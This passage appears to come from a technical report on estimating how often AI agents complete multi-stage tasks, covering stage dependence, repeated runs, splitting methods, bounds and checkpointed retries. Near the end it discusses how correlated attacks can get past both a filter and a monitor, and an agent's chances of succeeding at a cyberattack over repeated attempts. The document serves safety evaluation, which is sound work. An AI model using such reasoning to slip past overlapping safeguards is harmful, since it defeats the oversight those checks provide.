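For these counts, phi is 900/2,400, or 0.375. Multiplying phi squared by the number of instances gives the usual chi-squared statistic, which is 14.1 here. If the stages were independent, a value that large would occur in fewer than one in 5,000 tests.

The odds ratio is ad/bc, which is 5 here. When the agent fails stage 1, its odds of failing stage 2 are 25 to 15, compared with 15 to 45 when it passes stage 1. Analysts usually report the ratio's natural logarithm, which is zero under independence and 1.61 in this example. An empty cell would make the logarithm infinite, so Bhardwaj and colleagues add one half to each count, which changes the result here to 1.57.

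These statistics can disagree about which of two pairs is more dependent. In the experiment with pairs of agents, Bhardwaj and colleagues also calculated the overlap, which is the share of missions with at least one failure on which both agents failed. Two of their pairings came out in a different order depending on the measure:

| Second agent's model | Failure rates of the two agents | Overlap | Phi | Log odds ratio |
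|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller Mistral model | 39% and 51% | 0.74 | 0.75 | 4.88 |
| Google's Gemma 3 | 38% and 37% | 0.79 | 0.82 | 4.67 |

The pair that included Gemma was more dependent than the pair that included Mistral when measured by overlap and phi, and the difference in overlap was statistically significant. It was slightly less dependent when measured by the log odds ratio, but that difference was not significant. The results differ because Mistral, the weaker model, failed alone on 757 missions, compared with 225 for Gemma, and every such failure lowers the overlap. Unequal failure rates also limit phi. At these rates, phi could not have exceeded 0.79 for the Mistral pair or 0.98 for the Gemma pair, so the Mistral pair was closer to its maximum.

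When failures are rare, a single mission can change the log odds ratio considerably. The highest value in the study, 7.3, came from the secondary test of 1,901 missions, in which both agents nearly always passed. The overlap was only 0.29. The first agent never failed alone, so one cell was empty and the result depended heavily on the half added to that cell. One mission in that cell would have reduced the value to about 6.2, below the 6.7 for two copies of the same model. Bhardwaj and colleagues warn against using this number to rank such different tests.

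The log odds ratio seems the better choice for comparing the strength of dependence between pairs with moderately different failure rates. The evaluator needs the covariance to find the error in a two-stage product. In the 1,901-mission test, the covariance was only 0.016, despite the very high odds ratio.

### Counting failed stages

Ten stages make 45 pairs. If an evaluator tested each pair at the 5% level, about two would look dependent by chance even if all ten stages were independent. A single test of the number of failed stages per instance avoids this problem. If stage i fails with probability fᵢ, the number of failures has variance:

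variance = sum of fᵢ(1 − fᵢ) + 2 × sum of the covariances of all pairs

Under independence the second term is zero. Shared failures make it positive, because they produce more instances with no failures and more with many.

In the 200-instance data set from the alpha-factor section, the number of failed stages per instance has a mean of 1.15 and a variance of 2.13. If the four stages were independent and each failed 28.75% of the time, the variance would be 4 × 0.2875 × 0.7125, or 0.82. The observed variance is 2.6 times as large. For m stages with equal failure rates, this ratio equals 1 + (m − 1) times the average phi between pairs of stages, so the average phi here is about 0.53.

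To judge whether a ratio could be due to chance, the evaluator can repeatedly shuffle each stage's results among the instances and recalculate the variance each time. Shuffling preserves every stage rate but breaks any link between stages. With 200 instances and four stages, chance alone would rarely produce a ratio above 1.2.

The test has two serious limitations. It adds up the covariances of pairs of stages, so positive and negative ones can cancel, and it cannot detect a pattern that involves three stages at once. In the earlier three-stage example, where most instances contained a single trap, the ratio is 1.08. That suggests weak positive dependence, yet the product was about four times too high. The evaluator should therefore also count the instances with zero, one, two or more failures and compare these counts with those expected under independence.

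The test also works only if the agent actually attempts every stage. An evaluator who applied it to whole runs of a strict chain and counted every unreached stage as a failure would find dependence everywhere. For example, four stages that each have a conditional success rate of 0.7125, whatever happened earlier, would give a ratio of 2.8.

### Comparing two runs with one

Repeated runs allow a simple test of whether difficulty varies. If runs on the same instance are independent, then:

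chance that two runs both succeed = (average success rate)² + variance of the success rate between instances

This is Eckhardt and Lee's formula for redundant programs, with success in place of failure. For the earlier agent with a 0.9 chance on half the instances and 0.3 on the rest, it gives 0.45, compared with 0.36 if every instance were equally hard. The difference, 0.09, is the variance of the success chance across instances, so the standard deviation is 0.3.

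The evaluator should estimate the left-hand side by counting pairs of runs. If three of four runs on an instance succeed, three of the six pairs contain two successes, so the estimate is 0.5. Squaring the observed rate of 0.75 would give 0.56, which is too high on average because it includes chance variation between runs on the same instance as if it were a difference between instances.

Tasks in current tests can vary greatly in difficulty. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, ran 18 models 20 times on each of 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of single runs and completed 47.5% of the tasks in all 20 runs. If every task had been equally hard, it would have completed only about 0.03% of them in all 20 runs. UK AISI's *HiBayES*, which describes a statistical framework for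 evaluations, reports that agents always solved some GAIA tasks and never solved others. A binomial model therefore fitted their results less well than one that lets the success rate vary more.

Whole-task success can vary widely between instances even when the stages are independent. For example, an agent might always pass stage 3 on half the instances and never on the rest, while its chances at the other stages are the same on every instance. Multiplying the stage success rates still gives the correct whole-task rate, because difficulty affects only one stage. The evaluator should therefore apply the repeated-run test to each stage separately and then check whether the same instances are hard at several stages.

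Runs started in the same batch can also agree for reasons unrelated to difficulty, such as a shared server fault. To check for this, Zhao compared pairs of runs from the same batch with pairs from different batches in METR's data. In the newer of two data releases, the estimated extra correlation within batches was −0.04, with an interval from −0.18 to 0.09. This is weak evidence against a batch effect, because in simulations the test detected a true extra correlation of 0.1 only 5–13% of the time. In new tests, an evaluator can reduce the risk by spreading each instance's runs over several batches.

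Repeated runs cannot replace additional instances. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, derive the variance of an average success rate from M instances with N runs each:

variance = (variance between instances + average variance within an instance / N) / M

For the agent with rates of 0.9 and 0.3, the variance between instances is 0.09 and the average variance within an instance is 0.15. Ten runs on each of 20 instances give a standard error of 0.072. One run on each of 200 instances uses the same number of runs and gives 0.035. Unlimited runs on the 20 instances would only reduce the error to 0.067. But with one run per instance, the evaluator cannot separate the two kinds of variance, so a test for varied difficulty needs at least two runs per instance. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports that many studies give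 only the success rate of a single attempt, often from one run per task. Data with one run per task cannot be reused for this test.

### What remains after accounting for difficulty

If stages fail together, the evaluator may want to know whether one general difficulty explains it. Educational testers have a similar problem. Students who answer one question correctly tend to answer others correctly, mostly because some students are better than others. But answers to two questions about the same reading passage may be correlated even among students of equal ability. Testers call the absence of such correlations local independence.

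To test it on an agent, the evaluator can treat instances as the students and stages as the questions. Each instance gets an ease score z, and stage j succeeds with probability:

P(stage j succeeds) = F(aⱼ(z − bⱼ))

F is a curve that rises from 0 to 1, bⱼ is the difficulty of the stage, and aⱼ measures how sharply success at that stage depends on z. After fitting the model, the evaluator subtracts the predicted probability from each actual result (1 or 0) and correlates these residuals for every pair of stages, which gives Yen's Q3 statistic. A clearly positive value for stages 2 and 4 would suggest that they share something beyond general difficulty, such as a tool or skill that the other stages don't need.

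In this invented example, a single difficulty explains everything:

| Instances | Both stages pass | Only stage 1 passes | Only stage 2 passes | Both fail | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 easy | 81 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| 100 hard | 9 | 21 | 21 | 49 | 0 |
| All 200 | 90 | 30 | 30 | 50 | 0.375 |

The evaluator has to estimate the difficulty of each instance, and errors in that estimate distort Q3. A common solution is to compare each pair's residual correlation with the average across all pairs. For example, *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026) follows a rule that flags a pair if its correlation is at least 0.2 above the average. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) used the same threshold for questions in ordinary AI benchmarks and found about 1% of pairs above it in HellaSwag, a test of common sense, and 0.2% in GSM8K, a set of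 school maths problems. Separate benchmark questions are much less likely to depend on each other than the stages of one task.

*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) studies a closer parallel to stages. A language model judged 48 responses to each prompt against a list of criteria, so a response resembles a run and a criterion resembles a stage. On four datasets, a single quality score for each response explained 73–85% of the dependence between pairs of criteria. Since all 48 responses answered the same prompt, this score describes differences between runs rather than between instances.

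Yazdani and colleagues took two precautions that an evaluator of agents could copy. When testing a pair of criteria, they estimated the quality score from the other criteria only, so the pair could not influence it. They also generated artificial data from the fitted model, in which local independence holds exactly, and ran the same analysis on it to see how much residual correlation arises by chance. Most criteria passed this test. But among pairs with similar wording, 14–24% had an unusually high residual correlation, compared with 10–12% in the artificial data.

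The first precaution requires a fairly long task. With four stages, leaving out a pair leaves only two results for estimating an instance's difficulty, which is too few for a useful estimate. An evaluator can instead estimate difficulty from other agents' results on the same instances. But an instance can be harder for one agent than for others of equal ability, as Nguyen and Fithian's results suggest for METR's tasks. Any dependence that remains between stages after adjusting for this estimate may therefore reflect difficulty specific to the agent being evaluated.

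### Pooling agents or task types

Combining results from several agents, as an evaluator with few results might do, can create dependence between stages that no single agent has. The last table shows this if its two rows are read as a strong agent and a weak one instead of easy and hard instances. Each agent's stages are independent, so the product is right for both. The combined results have a phi of 0.375, because success at stage 1 makes it more likely that the strong agent made the attempt.

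Pooling agents can also make independent stages look negatively dependent. Suppose one agent passes stage 1 in 90% of runs and stage 2 in 30%, another has those rates reversed, and each agent's stages are independent. Each agent then passes both stages in 27% of runs. The pooled pass rate is 60% for each stage, which would give a joint rate of 36% if the stages were independent in the pooled data. The actual joint rate is still 27%, so the pooled phi is −0.375.

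The remedy is to calculate the statistics for each agent separately before averaging them. In a shuffling test, the evaluator should shuffle results only within each agent.

Differences between task types belong in the calculation if the evaluator is estimating an agent's success rate over the whole mixture of tasks, but not if the question concerns one type. Mixing types also makes it hard to tell whether a change in dependence between two tests comes from the agent or the mixture.

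In a three-agent design, Bhardwaj and colleagues changed the model of only one agent, so the dependence between the other two should have stayed constant. None of 15 comparisons found a significant change in that dependence, which makes it less likely that a different mixture of missions explained their main result. An evaluator who changes the prompt or tools for one stage could run the same check on a pair of stages that the change should not affect.

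### How many instances a test needs

For two stages, a standard approximation gives the number of instances needed to detect a given phi:

n ≈ [(1.96 + 0.84)/φ]²

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the dependence. Detecting a phi of 0.2 requires about 196 instances, and a phi of 0.1 about 785, while the phi of 0.375 from the earlier table requires only 56. Running each of 49 instances four times also gives 196 results, but this doesn't meet the requirement because runs on the same instance are not independent.

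Testing all pairs of stages together takes fewer instances than testing one pair at a time. If every pair among four stages has a phi of 0.2, the variance test needs about 40 instances. The same reasoning applies to repeated runs of one stage. Detecting a phi of 0.2 between runs takes about 196 instances with two runs each, or about 40 with four.

The approximation is unreliable when a cell of the table has only a few expected results, so the evaluator should use an exact or shuffling test in that case. For example, if two stages are independent and each succeeds 10% of the time, both would succeed on about two of 196 instances. At such low success rates, even a modest phi matters, since a phi of 0.2 would raise the joint success rate from 1% to 2.8%.

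A test may miss dependence because it has too few instances. With 50 instances and an observed phi of 0.1, the 95% interval runs from about −0.18 to 0.37, so the result is compatible with both independence and the dependence in the 100-instance table. Even a phi of 0.2 can cause a large error in a long chain. It could arise if the agent passes each stage 82% of the time on half the instances and 38% on the rest. With ten stages, the joint success rate would then be about 11 times the product of the stage success rates. Before treating the stages as independent, an evaluator should calculate the error in the product at the upper end of the interval for phi.

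## How can a biased estimate be corrected?

A product estimate can be wrong because stages depend on each other, or because they are harder in a full run than from a clean start. An evaluator avoids both problems by running the whole task and counting successes. If successes are too rare to count, the evaluator can restart the agent from states it reached in its own earlier runs. The evaluator can also adjust stage rates already measured, using a model of difficulty or a beta or alpha factor borrowed from another task, but this requires stronger assumptions. An evaluator who trusts none of these assumptions can report a range instead of a single number.

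We can test these corrections on the invented data set from the alpha-factor section because we already know its joint success rate. The agent attempted four stages on each of 200 instances and passed all four on 100, a rate of 0.500. Suppose the failures were spread evenly across the four stages. Each stage then has a marginal success rate of 0.7125, so the product estimate is 0.258, and the agent passes both stages in any given pair on 61.7% of instances.

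### Counting complete runs

Counting how many complete runs succeed requires no model of dependence between stages, no fixed order of milestones and no prepared start states. It assumes only that the tested instances are representative and that runs on different instances are independent. In the example, 100 successes on 200 instances give a 95% interval of about 0.43 to 0.57 for the success rate.

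The drawback is the number of runs required. After N runs, the standard error as a share of the true success rate P is √[(1 − P)/(NP)]. Reducing the standard error to a fifth of P takes 25 runs if the agent succeeds half the time, but about 25,000 if it succeeds once in 1,000. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes the same difficulty with rare faults in models' output. Two thousand runs per model typically contained no failures, so they could not show whether fine-tuning had made failures rarer.

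An evaluator who checks the results after every run and stops when they look good will also get a biased answer. Bhardwaj and colleagues describe a test that allows for this. To show that the success rate is above some value p₀, the evaluator starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it after each run by:

1 + λ(y − p₀)

Here y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and λ is a number between 0 and 1/p₀ that the evaluator chooses in advance. If the true success rate is p₀ or lower, the score has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. With p₀ = 0.8 and λ = 0.625, each success multiplies the score by 1.125 and each failure halves it, so 26 successes in a row would raise it past 20. In 8,000 simulated series with a true rate of exactly 0.8, the score reached 20 in at most 4.7% of series for each of the six values of λ tested.

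To show that a dangerous success is rare, the evaluator would apply the same test to failures. The guarantee requires that the next run's chance never exceed p₀, whatever the earlier results. Repeated runs on one easy instance would violate this, so each run should use a new one.

### Restarting from the agent's own states

When complete successes are too rare to count, the evaluator can estimate conditional stage rates by saving successful runs partway through and continuing from there. This technique is called multilevel splitting. Cérou and Guyader (2014), in *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting*, trace it to the 1950s, when physicists used it to study how particles pass through matter. López and Azarbahram (2026), in *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks*, use a version with fixed levels to estimate rare failures of wireless networks. For an agent, it would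 work as follows:

1. Run the agent M times from the beginning, on randomly chosen instances, and save the state of every run that passes stage 1.
2. Draw M of the saved states at random, allowing repeats.
3. Continue each of them through stage 2 with fresh randomness, and save the runs that pass.
4. Repeat for the remaining stages, then multiply the proportions that passed each stage.

The result is the chain rule with measured conditional rates.

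The random draw matters because the start states must appear in the same proportions as in the agent's own successful runs. In the earlier mixture of easy and hard instances, easy ones make up 75% of those that pass stage 1. A random draw keeps that proportion on average, and so gives the correct conditional rate of 0.75 for stage 2. Restarting from equal numbers of easy and hard instances would lower this rate to 0.60, which is the marginal rate. Choosing the tidiest or fastest runs would raise it to 0.90 if all of them were easy.

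A saved state must also include everything that could affect the rest of the run. *Benchmarking the Residual* lists the state of the environment, the history the agent can see, the information revealed so far and the budget for the stage. Saving all this is practical for at least some agents. The *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) describes a system that saves both the software state and the agent's context at verified milestones, then explores different ways to finish the task. Its developers use it to collect training data, but an evaluator could use it to estimate conditional rates.

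Splitting becomes unreliable when few runs pass a stage. Suppose only five runs pass stage 1 in the mixture of easy and hard instances, and the evaluator continues each 20 times. The estimated rate for stage 2 has a standard error of about 0.12, compared with 0.04 for 100 separately reached states continued once each. The 100 continuations give almost no more information than the five states they came from, and the same problem affects every later stage. If no run passes, the estimate is zero, even if the true rate is higher.

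López and Azarbahram reduce this risk by testing each stage until it reaches a target number of successes. Stopping on a success makes the estimate slightly too high. For a stage with a 10% success rate and a target of 20 successes, the bias is about 4.5%, and over four such stages it grows to about 19%. Dividing the number of successes minus one by the number of attempts minus one removes the bias at each stage.

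The choice of stages also affects precision. Cérou and Guyader note that, for a given number of attempts per stage, the error is smallest when all the conditional rates are equal. For a 1-in-1,000 task, stage rates of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.01 give nearly four times the variance of three rates of 0.1. If the evaluator can score partial progress, an adaptive version of splitting sets the levels during the test, for example by always continuing from the most advanced 75% of runs. Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset (2014) proved in *Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms in an idealized case* that this kind of estimate is unbiased if every replacement run is an exact random draw from the runs that got far enough.

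A progress score could also account for alternative solutions, which made the milestone estimates of Højmark and colleagues too low. If completing the task always earns the highest score, every successful run crosses every threshold, whatever route it took. A score that measures progress poorly makes the estimate noisier but does not exclude any successes. Højmark and colleagues recommended rare-event sampling methods for tasks without natural milestones.

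They also point out that the milestone method closely resembles subset simulation, a form of splitting that engineers use to estimate how often structures fail. Subset simulation makes small random changes to a saved input instead of continuing a saved run, and keeps the new version only if it still meets the current threshold. This suits problems in which the input, rather than what happens during the run, determines the outcome.

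Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, applied subset simulation to prompts that make a model write far too much or repeat itself. Their method draws N prompts, keeps the fraction p₀ with the most extreme responses, and varies those to produce N new prompts whose responses are at least as extreme. It repeats this until the responses reach the target. For example, if p₀ is 0.1 and 30 of 100 prompts meet the target after two rounds, the estimated probability is 0.1² × 0.3, or 0.003.

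Eshra and colleagues needed only 200 evaluations for some of their estimates. However, they drew the prompts from an artificial distribution built from another model's numerical representations of words, so they warn against reading the results as rates in ordinary use. Estimates from an agent's saved states have the same limitation if those states come from unrepresentative instances.

### Modelling the difficulty of each instance

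Corrections to existing stage results can account for shared difficulty but not for the effects of a clean start. When the two errors cancel, as in the earlier example with a 27% reduction at later stages, correcting only for shared difficulty would make the estimate about 2.6 times too high. An evaluator should therefore check how clean starts affect the stage rates before making any of the corrections below.

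The beta-binomial model assumes that each instance has one success probability z, which applies at every stage. It also assumes that z varies between instances according to a beta distribution with parameters a and b, and that the stages are otherwise independent. The joint success rate for m stages is then the average of zᵐ:

joint success rate = a/(a + b) × (a + 1)/(a + b + 1) × … × (a + m − 1)/(a + b + m − 1)

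To fit the model to the 200 instances, we can set a/(a + b) to the stage success rate of 0.7125, and 1/(a + b + 1) to 0.53, the average phi coefficient between stages. This gives a ≈ 0.63 and b ≈ 0.25, so the estimate is:

0.7125 × 0.866 × 0.912 × 0.935 = 0.526

The four factors are the predicted conditional rates. If the stages have very different success rates, the evaluator can instead use the ease-score model from the previous section and average the product of the stage probabilities over the fitted range of scores.

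Raising each instance's observed success rate to the power m would overcorrect, because it exaggerates chance variation, as Milletarì and Kundu explain for repeated runs. For example, an agent that passes each of four stages independently with probability 0.5 has a true joint success rate of 0.0625, but raising its observed share of passed stages to the fourth power gives 0.166 on average. The beta-binomial model avoids this by separating chance variation from real differences between instances.

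The beta-binomial model can still move an estimate in the wrong direction. In the earlier three-stage example, most instances contained a single trap, and phi was small but positive. The model would therefore raise the estimate from 0.125 to 0.14, although the true joint rate was 0.03.

### Borrowing a beta or alpha factor

If no one has tested several stages on the same instances, the evaluator has no data to fit a difficulty model and may have to borrow a measure of dependence from another task. The corrected estimate then depends heavily on how the original analysts calculated that measure, even when the two tasks are identical.

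In the 200-instance data, 190 of the 230 stage failures happened on instances where another stage failed too. Counting all of these as shared failures gives a beta of 190/230, or 0.83. The probability of a shared failure is then 0.83 × 0.2875, or about 0.238, and the series formula gives:

0.258/(1 − 0.238)³ ≈ 0.581

The beta-factor model assumes that a shared failure affects every stage, so an analyst might count only the 30 instances where all four stages failed. That gives a beta of 0.52 and a joint success rate of 0.420. Fitting beta to pairs of stages instead gives 0.61 and a joint rate of 0.462. The same data can produce estimates from 0.42 to 0.58.

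Borrowing beta from other systems widens the range further. For example, the IAEA's screening value of 0.1 would give a joint rate of 0.28, while the 0.95 implied by the experiment with two copies of one model would give 0.67. An evaluator with no reason to prefer either source should report the whole range and the source of each value.

The earlier alpha-factor calculations gave 0.595 with independent basic events and exactly 0.500 with mutually exclusive ones. The second result was exact only because the alphas came from the same data. If another task had the same stage failure rate but an αₜ between 2.0 and 2.6 instead of 2.3, its alphas would give joint rates between 0.43 and 0.56 under the exclusive formula.

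### Bounds that allow any dependence

An evaluator who knows only the marginal rates can still limit the joint success rate. It cannot exceed the lowest stage rate. At the other extreme, the failures might never overlap, in which case the joint rate is 1 minus the sum of the failure rates, or zero if that sum is more than 1. These are the Fréchet limits:

max(0, p₁ + … + pₘ − (m − 1)) ≤ joint success rate ≤ lowest stage rate

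For the 200 instances, the failure rates add up to 1.15, so the limits are 0 and 0.713. Bhardwaj and colleagues note that the lower limit is zero whenever the average stage success rate is at most 1 − 1/m for m stages, which is 0.75 for four stages and 0.9 for ten. The upper limit may still help an evaluator rule out a dangerous ability.

Testing pairs of stages on the same instances narrows the range of possible joint success rates. Four stages have 16 possible patterns of success and failure. A linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem, can find the lowest and highest joint success rates among all the probabilities for these patterns that match the measured stage and pair rates. Bhardwaj and colleagues proved that these limits are as tight as the measured rates allow, because some set of matching probabilities produces each limit.

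In the 200-instance example, we can find both limits by hand. All four stages cannot succeed together more often than any two of them, so the joint rate is at most 0.617. For the lower limit, we take the number of pairs that pass on an instance, subtract the number of stages that pass, and halve the result. This gives 1 if all four stages pass and either 0 or −½ if fewer do, so its average cannot exceed the joint success rate. On average, 3.70 pairs and 2.85 stages pass per instance, so the joint rate is at least (3.70 − 2.85)/2, or 0.425.

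| Method | Calculation | Joint success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Direct count | 100/200 | 0.500 |
| Product estimate | 0.7125⁴ | 0.258 |
| Beta factor of 0.83 | 0.258/0.762³ | 0.581 |
| Alpha factors, independent basic events | 0.95⁴ × 0.9833⁶ × 0.9875⁴ × 0.85 | 0.595 |
| Beta-binomial model | 0.7125 × 0.866 × 0.912 × 0.935 | 0.526 |
| Fréchet limits | Stage rates only | 0 to 0.713 |
| Pairwise limits | Stage and pair rates | 0.425 to 0.617 |

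The beta-binomial model comes closest to the direct count, but this could easily differ for other data. The pairwise limits exclude the product estimate and require no assumption about why the stages fail together. Including the rate at which each group of three stages passes would narrow the limits to 0.483 and 0.513.

The models also differ more when an evaluator extends them to untested stages. If the task had ten such stages instead of four, the product estimate would be 0.034 and the beta-binomial estimate 0.42. The beta-factor model would give 0.39 with a beta of 0.83, but only 0.19 with the beta of 0.61 from the pairs.

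None of these bounds allow for sampling error. Bhardwaj and colleagues tested four copies of one model on 717 missions, and all four copies passed the same mission in 53.3% of cases. They calculated limits for this test with and without allowing for sampling error.

| Rates used | Limits without sampling error | Limits with sampling error |
|---|---|---|
| Single agents and pairs | 0.508 to 0.557 | 0.246 to 0.609 |
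| Single agents, pairs and groups of three | 0.527 to 0.534 | 0.412 to 0.596 |

Sampling error widens the range so much because the calculation allows all the measured rates to be wrong at once. A direct count of the same missions gives a 95% lower limit of about 0.50, well above 0.412. Bounds from pairs or groups are therefore most useful when the evaluator can test only two or three stages on each instance, and so cannot count complete successes.

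More measurements can loosen the limits, because the evaluator must usually widen each interval with every rate added to keep the overall chance of error at 5%. Bhardwaj and colleagues avoid this by fixing the interval width in advance for the largest set of rates they might use. In the four-agent experiment, this lowered the pairwise limit only from 0.246 to 0.236.

The linear program also doubles in size with each added stage. It is easy to solve for eight stages, which have 256 patterns, but 20 stages have over a million. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest dividing a long chain into shorter ones and combining their limits, which makes the result less precise.

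### When more data makes a correction worse

A fitted model's confidence interval usually accounts for sampling error but not for the possibility that the model is wrong. Bhardwaj and colleagues proved that this can make a lower confidence limit fail almost every time if the sample is large enough. If the model fits the stage and pair rates perfectly but predicts too high a joint success rate, the lower limit moves up towards that prediction as data accumulate, and eventually it almost always lies above the true rate.

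The two three-stage examples mentioned earlier have identical stage and pair rates but joint success rates of 0.392 and 0.330. A Gaussian one-factor model assumes that one hidden score, much like shared difficulty, makes success more or less likely at every stage. When fitted to these examples, it correctly predicts 0.392 for the first but predicts the same rate for the second.

For each sample size, they generated 200 data sets and calculated a lower limit that should be below the true rate 95% of the time. The table shows how often it was:

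| Missions | Model correct | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 95% | 36% |
| 500 | 96% | 7% |
| 1,000 | 96% | 3% |
| 2,000 | 94% | 1% |

The limits from the linear program were below the true rate in all 1,600 data sets. These results replace an earlier simulation in which Bhardwaj and colleagues generated the data from the Gaussian model itself. The effect could not occur in that simulation because the model was correct.

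The same problem could affect an evaluator who wants an upper limit on a dangerous ability. If the model underestimates the joint rate, more data will eventually push the upper limit below the true rate.

A small bias matters more as the sample grows. In the 200-instance data, the beta-binomial estimate is 0.026 too high. If its sampling error is about the same as that of a direct count, its 95% interval extends about 0.07 either side and easily includes the correct value, 0.500. With 20,000 instances in the same proportions, the interval would extend only about 0.007 either side and exclude 0.500.

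An evaluator can sometimes detect the problem by comparing the model's predictions with results not used to fit it. The beta-binomial model uses only the mean and variance of the number of failed stages. It predicts about 29 instances with one failed stage and 19 with three, but the data have 40 and 10. If the model were correct, differences this large would occur in only about 1% of samples. In the three-stage simulation, stage and pair rates alone did not allow this check, because they were the same in both examples.

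### When the agent can save its progress

The corrections so far concern a single run. In real use, an agent may try many times, and its overall chance of success depends on how much progress it keeps after a failure. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) studies this for a task with k milestones in a fixed order. The agent has B attempts, each at a single milestone, and a failure sends it back to its last checkpoint, or to the beginning if it has none.

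Under their assumptions, the probability of completing the task is at most the product of the milestone success rates multiplied by:

C(B − k + a, a)

Here a is the number of segments into which checkpoints divide the task, and C counts combinations, as in the alpha-factor formulas. To finish, the agent must pass through each segment once without a failure. The formula counts the possible timings of these final passes and adds up their probabilities to give the limit.

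With four milestones and 100 attempts, the multiplier is 97 if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning. One checkpoint after the second milestone raises it to 4,753, and a checkpoint after every milestone raises it to about 3.9 million. If each milestone has a success rate of 1 in 1,000, the agent's chance of finishing is about 1 in 10 billion without checkpoints and about 4 in a million with a checkpoint after every milestone.

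Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues applied their method to one of the tests by Phuong and colleagues, in which two early Gemini models had to implement a research paper. Each model failed all ten unguided attempts at each of the four milestones. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculated the largest number of attempts a model could have while they could still show, with 97.5% confidence, that its chance of finishing was at most 1%. If every failure sent the model back to the beginning, the limit was 169 attempts by the formula and 185 by a more exact computer calculation, but it was only 10 if the model kept all its progress.

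They also proved how much testing such a guarantee requires when every test attempt fails. To show that an agent with a million attempts at four milestones has at most a 1-in-10,000 chance of finishing, an evaluator needs about 1,200 failed test attempts if failures erase all progress, and about 16 million if the agent keeps its progress. When the target risk is very low, the most efficient plan divides the tests equally among the milestones in segments the agent rarely completes and assigns almost none to segments it nearly always completes.

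These guarantees do not correct for a shared cause of success. They require that the agent's chance of passing each milestone never exceed the rate measured in the test, whatever happened earlier in its attempts. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call this the transport assumption, and stage tests cannot check it. In their counterexample, a hidden factor is present with probability r and makes every attempt succeed. Tests from fresh starts would measure a success rate of r at each of two milestones. Multiplying these rates gives a probability of r² that the agent passes both in two attempts, but the true probability is r. If r is 0.1, the estimate is 1% and the true probability is 10%.

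At 97.5% confidence, the 40 failed attempts are compatible with a success rate of up to 8.8% at every milestone. If successes at the milestones are independent, the agent's chance of passing all four is at most 0.088⁴, or about 1 in 17,000. If they can share a cause, only the Fréchet limit applies, and the chance could be as high as 8.8%.

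## What does the error change in a safety decision?

If the product estimate is too low, a company that wants an agent to process insurance claims may reject one that would have done the job well. When an evaluator uses the same method to decide whether an agent could carry out a cyberattack, an estimate that is too low could lead a developer to release a dangerous model without enough safeguards. The estimate can also be too high if a full run makes stages harder. The company may then deploy an unreliable agent, and the evaluator may call for safeguards that the model does not need.

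Multiplying stage rates can underestimate success much more on dangerous tasks, where stage rates are often low, than on tasks for which companies consider deploying agents, where the agents mostly pass nearly every stage. In the earlier mixture of easy and hard instances, the product of the four stage rates is 0.130, but the true rate of passing all four stages is 0.332. If a developer required stronger safeguards at a success rate of 0.2, the product would fall below that threshold even though the true rate is above it.

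Developers may also multiply the miss rates of redundant safeguards, such as a filter and a monitor, to estimate how often an attack gets past both. If the same attacks tend to fool both, this makes the protection look better than it is.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the decision should determine which kind of estimate to use. Setting a risk threshold may require upper bounds, while lower bounds may be enough for choosing which risks to reduce first. But lower bounds rank risks correctly only if they are all too low by a similar factor. Suppose a second agent passes each of four stages 65% of the time on every instance. The product of its stage pass rates, 0.179, is accurate and higher than the 0.130 for the agent in the mixture. Ranking by the product would put the second agent first, although the agent in the mixture completes the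 task nearly twice as often.

### How repeated attempts can reverse the error

An attacker who fails can often try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability s, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

1 − (1 − s)ᵏ

If s is the product, 0.130, ten attempts give a 0.75 chance of at least one success. In this worked illustration, however, all ten attempts are on the same instance, so the difficulty doesn't change between attempts. On an easy instance, a single attempt completes all four stages with probability 0.656, so ten attempts almost always produce a success. On a hard instance that probability is 0.008, and the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is only 8%. Averaged over the two kinds of instance, the chance of at least one success is 0.54.

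| Attempts | Product taken at face value | Same instance every time | New instance every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.130 | 0.332 | 0.332 |
| 2 | 0.242 | 0.449 | 0.554 |
| 5 | 0.500 | 0.518 | 0.867 |
| 10 | 0.750 | 0.539 | 0.982 |
| 50 | 0.999 | 0.667 | 1.000 |

For repeated attempts on one instance, the product underestimates the chance of at least one success for up to five attempts and overestimates it from six onwards. Multiplying the stage rates makes s too low, which lowers the estimate, while treating the attempts as independent raises it. An evaluator who corrected only s, from 0.130 to 0.332, would get 0.98 for ten attempts, which is further from the truth than the uncorrected estimate.

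The last column is correct for an attacker who moves to a new target on each attempt. An agent's chance of breaking into one particular company in ten attempts may therefore be 0.54, while its chance of breaking into at least one of ten companies is 0.98. A threshold for a dangerous ability should specify which probability it refers to.

The third column assumes that attempts on the same instance are independent, so a failure doesn't change the next attempt's chance of success. An agent would do better than the column shows if it learned from its failures, and worse if a failed attempt alerted the defenders.

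### Risk models that multiply along a pathway

Stage rates can feed into larger models that estimate the harm from AI misuse. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a general method from SaferAI, an AI risk-management organisation. The method multiplies the number of attempts by the probability that an attempt succeeds and by the damage from each success. The probability of success is calculated by multiplying the probabilities for each step of the attack.

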